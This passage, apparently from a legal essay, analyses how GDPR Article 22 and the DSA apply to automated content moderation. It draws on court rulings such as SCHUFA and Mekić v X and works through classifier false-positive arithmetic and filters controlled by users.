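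The contract exception is the most realistic one for a platform, since users do not give explicit consent by accepting its terms at sign-up. The platform would have to show that it could not provide a moderated service without automated decisions. The volume of posts supports that argument for hiding a threat within seconds, but hardly for closing an account permanently, which can wait for a moderator.

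Even where an exception applies, Article 22(4) forbids basing these automated decisions on special-category data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. The exception for data that people have manifestly made public might allow training on an author's post about their own faith, but it does not apply to these decisions. A platform should therefore leave any serious decision that depends on such a post to a moderator.

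In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German credit agency SCHUFA had calculated how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a lender turned her down. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court's reasoning could also apply to a platform that buys scores from another company, or whose moderators confirm almost everything the classifier flags.

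Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR adds a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The CJEU held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the system had reached that result. Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025), in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, explain that a general description of the algorithm is not enough, but the right does not extend to the mathematical formula as such. A layperson must be able to follow the explanation and use it to contest the decision.

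The Court suggested that a company could tell people how much the result would have changed with different data. Suppose Ben writes "Our clown is back on Saturday", the classifier scores the post 0.74, and the platform hides everything above 0.70. The platform could tell him that the post would have scored 0.20 without the word "clown". Ben could then reply that he belongs to a circus club.

### The restriction on Danny Mekić's account

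A Dutch case applied these rules to a social network. On 11 October 2023 Danny Mekić, a PhD candidate, criticised the EU's plans to scan private chats in a post on X (formerly Twitter). The post linked to a news article and contained the word "kinderporno" (child pornography). X's detection system flagged it as possible child sexual exploitation, and Mekić's account and posts temporarily stopped appearing in searches. X did not tell him, and he found out from other users. On 16 October X lifted the restriction after a further review found it unjustified.

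X argued that its decision to restrict the account was not solely automated because people had set the detection system's parameters. The Amsterdam District Court rejected this on 4 July 2024 because nobody had taken part in the decision (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). It held that human involvement begins only when someone with the authority to change the restriction reviews it, taking all the relevant data into account.

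The court also found that the restriction could affect Mekić significantly. He used the account to promote himself professionally, so losing visibility affected his work. The court added that X might have reported him to NCMEC, an American organisation that combats child abuse, and that he might then have been unable to enter the United States. This second reason is weaker than the first, since the court found too little evidence that X had made such a report.

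The court accepted that X could restrict the account while it investigated. It found X in breach for failing to inform Mekić when it imposed the restriction and for answering his access request inadequately. The court gave X a month to provide the information, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay. It did not decide whether one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) covered the restriction.

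A day later, in a separate small claim, the Court of Amsterdam (2024) ruled on the same restriction under the DSA. It found that X had breached the duty to give reasons. It also found a breach of the duty to provide users with a single point of contact, according to *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024). Leerssen (2024) writes in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case* that, to his knowledge, this was the first award of damages under the DSA.

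In August 2024, X offered Mekić some of the data if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, but he refused. In March 2025 the district court declined to lift the penalty, finding that X could have complied but chose to give only limited information, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*. X released notes from Guano, its internal log of moderation actions, but blacked out large parts, saying they were trade secrets.

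On 14 April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely ruled against X after reading the full notes itself. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that X could not show how giving this user his content labels would help anyone evade its systems. X was allowed to withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, because response times could help people who run bots. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, the Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament that X had to comply with the judgment immediately. According to ICTRecht, the deciding issue in the appeal was trade secrets, not Article 22.

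A platform with a federated classifier would find it even harder to claim that its model is secret, because it sends the parameters to every participating phone. It might still be able to claim secrecy for its thresholds and its rules for suspending accounts.

### Which moderation measures are serious enough

The district court used guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party to decide whether an effect was significant. The effect must be great or important enough to deserve attention. A decision can qualify if it could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent effect or, at the extreme, exclude people or discriminate against them. The same measure can therefore affect one person significantly but not another.

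| Measure | Probably not significant | Probably significant |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a post | A joke in a long comment thread | A trader's main listing, or a candidate's post on the eve of an election |
| Limiting reach | One post ranks lower for a day | A whole account disappears from search, and its owner needs it for work |
| Suspending an account | A one-hour pause on commenting | Permanent closure, or the loss of a paid subscription |

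Cancelling a paid subscription probably also has a legal effect, because it ends a contract. PPC Land's *European Data Protection Board clarifies DSA compliance for marketers* reports that, under the EDPB's draft guidelines on the DSA, algorithmic curation, which influences a post's reach, can be an Article 22 decision if it affects users significantly. Digital Watch's *EDPB issues guidelines on GDPR-DSA tension for platforms* (2025) reports that the draft also advises against automated decisions with legal effects when platforms search for illegal content on their own initiative.

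In a Belgian case that also concerned reach, Meta had reduced the visibility of a politician's Facebook page. The Court of Appeal in Ghent found that no person had intervened and that the politician could not contest the measure. This breached Article 22(3), according to IRIS Merlin, a database of European media law. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* notes that Meta had also failed to tell him that automated decision-making existed, or to explain its logic and consequences.

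Losing one comment may be trivial, but if three automatic removals lead to an automatic suspension, the platform has to treat the suspension as an automated decision. A moderator who sees only that the user has three strikes is not reviewing all the relevant data.

### How many people the classifier would wrongly flag

The table applies the precision and recall of Leonidou and colleagues' two federated classifiers to 1,000 posts, 80 of them harmful, the same mix as in their test set. The classifier trained on balanced data has a recall of 77% and a precision of 40%, so it would flag about 154 posts, 92 of them wrongly.

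| | Trained on 50% harmful tweets | Trained on 10% harmful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts caught, out of 80 | 62 | 40 |
| Harmful posts missed | 18 | 40 |
| Harmless posts flagged, out of 920 | 92 | 9 |
| Total flags | 154 | 49 |
| Flags per day on two million posts | 308,000 | 98,000 |

The example platform would handle two million posts a day if each of its million users wrote two. If a moderator spent 30 seconds on each flag and worked six hours a day, the platform would need about 430 moderators to review the first classifier's flags and 135 to review the second's. A platform that cannot afford that many moderators will be tempted to let the software decide.

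Suppose the platform suspends anyone with three flagged posts in a month. Someone who writes 60 harmless posts that month would have about a 95% chance of suspension under the first classifier, which flags one harmless post in ten. Under the second, which flags about one in 100, the chance would be 2%, or about 20,000 suspensions for every million such users. This calculation assumes that errors fall at random. In practice, they would be more common for people whose dialect or subject matter the classifier handles poorly, so some users would be suspended repeatedly.

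The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common abuse is. If only 1% of posts in a hobby group are harmful, the first classifier would catch about eight of the ten harmful posts in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 99 others, so only 7% of its flags would be right.

Mondaq's *Layered approach needed for compliance* notes that the EDPB's draft warns of the same problem on very large services, where the errors can damage reputations and restrict lawful speech. EDRi (2025), a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the warning in its consultation response. The arithmetic shows that a platform with one million users has the problem too.

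Under the GDPR's accuracy principle, the platform should be careful about how it records a classifier's result. If a harmless post scores 0.74, the platform can accurately record that score, but a record saying the user posted abuse would be false, and the user could demand its correction under Article 16. The fairness principle also concerns how errors are spread across users. An average false-alarm rate of 1% would be hard to defend if it were 0.5% for most users and 5% for speakers of a minority dialect, so the platform should measure the rate for each group it can lawfully identify.

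### When nobody at the platform can see the message

Several DSA duties assume that someone can look at the content. The platform can do this for public posts however it trained the classifier, because it hosts them. It can't do this for encrypted messages that only the phones in the conversation can read. For example, a classifier on Ana's phone might score a message from Ben 0.74, and the phone might send the platform only that score. If the platform then restricts Ben's account, it does so without being able to read the message.

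**Statement of reasons.** When a hosting service restricts content or an account for illegality or a breach of its terms, Article 17 of the DSA requires it to state the restriction, the facts it relied on, any use of automated means, the legal or contractual ground, and how to seek redress. The platform could say that software had flagged a message, but it would not know the facts. Irion and colleagues make the same objection to vague explanations under the GDPR. If a platform says only that an account broke the rules at some point, the user has nothing specific to dispute.

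**Human review of complaints.** Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to accept complaints for at least six months after a decision, and to decide them under the supervision of qualified staff, not by automated means alone. People who reported content can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Staff who see only a classifier score of 0.74 cannot tell whether Ben was threatening Ana or joking about the circus. Ben could submit his copy of the message, but he could edit it first. Message franking, a cryptographic technique, lets a platform verify that a submitted message is the one that was sent, but somebody must still submit it. If Ana's phone deletes its training copies quickly, as storage limitation suggests, she may no longer have the message when Ben complains.

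**Published error rates.** Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires yearly reports that include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. Phones could count how often users overrule the filter and send only a masked total. But people overrule a filter when they notice a mistake, so the total would be a poor measure of the threats it missed. Error rates measured on public posts might not hold for private conversations. A platform could invite people to donate random samples of their messages for checking, but this would require consent from everyone in those conversations and would move the messages off the device.

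Small companies, with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in annual turnover or assets, are generally exempt from the complaint and reporting duties, but they must still give reasons. A service that offers only private messaging may not count as an online platform under the DSA, in which case Article 20 would not apply to it. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limits, so Ben could still demand a human review of a significant automated decision.

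The platform should therefore not punish anyone based on a score that nobody can check. X could correct its mistake about Mekić's post because it could read the text, but it could not have read a message held only on users' phones.

### A filter the user controls

Ana could instead switch on a filter that moves suspected abuse into a separate folder on her phone, without reporting anything to the platform.

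| | A filter that Ana switches on | Enforcement by the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | Ana | The platform |
| Effect of a false alarm | A harmless message waits in Ana's folder | A post disappears for everyone, or its author loses an account |
| Who can correct it | Ana, by opening the folder | A moderator, usually after a complaint |
| Article 22 of the GDPR | Unlikely to apply | Applies if the effect is significant and no person decides |
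| DSA reasons and complaints | Unlikely to apply, since the platform has restricted nobody | Apply, subject to the exemptions |
| What has to leave the phone | Nothing | Enough for someone to check the decision |

The same errors do much less damage here. If Ana received 1,000 messages with the same mix as the test set, the first classifier would put 154 in the folder, 92 of them harmless. Users can set their own thresholds, so Ana might raise hers if she found that irritating, while someone facing a harassment campaign might lower theirs.

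The argument is weaker if the platform switches the filter on for everyone. Most people never change a default, so a trader whose messages landed in a million hidden folders would be in much the same position as Mekić. The platform would have chosen the threshold, and a court could reasonably treat the result as a restriction the platform had imposed.

A personal filter also leaves the abuser free to write to someone else. It wouldn't help Marta either, because the rest of the town could still read her neighbours' posts after they were hidden from her. The platform still has to act on public posts and people who send repeated threats, and a report button can connect the personal filter to the platform's moderation. If Ana opens the folder, finds a real threat and reports it, a moderator can read the message, hear Ben's side and give him reasons that he can contest.
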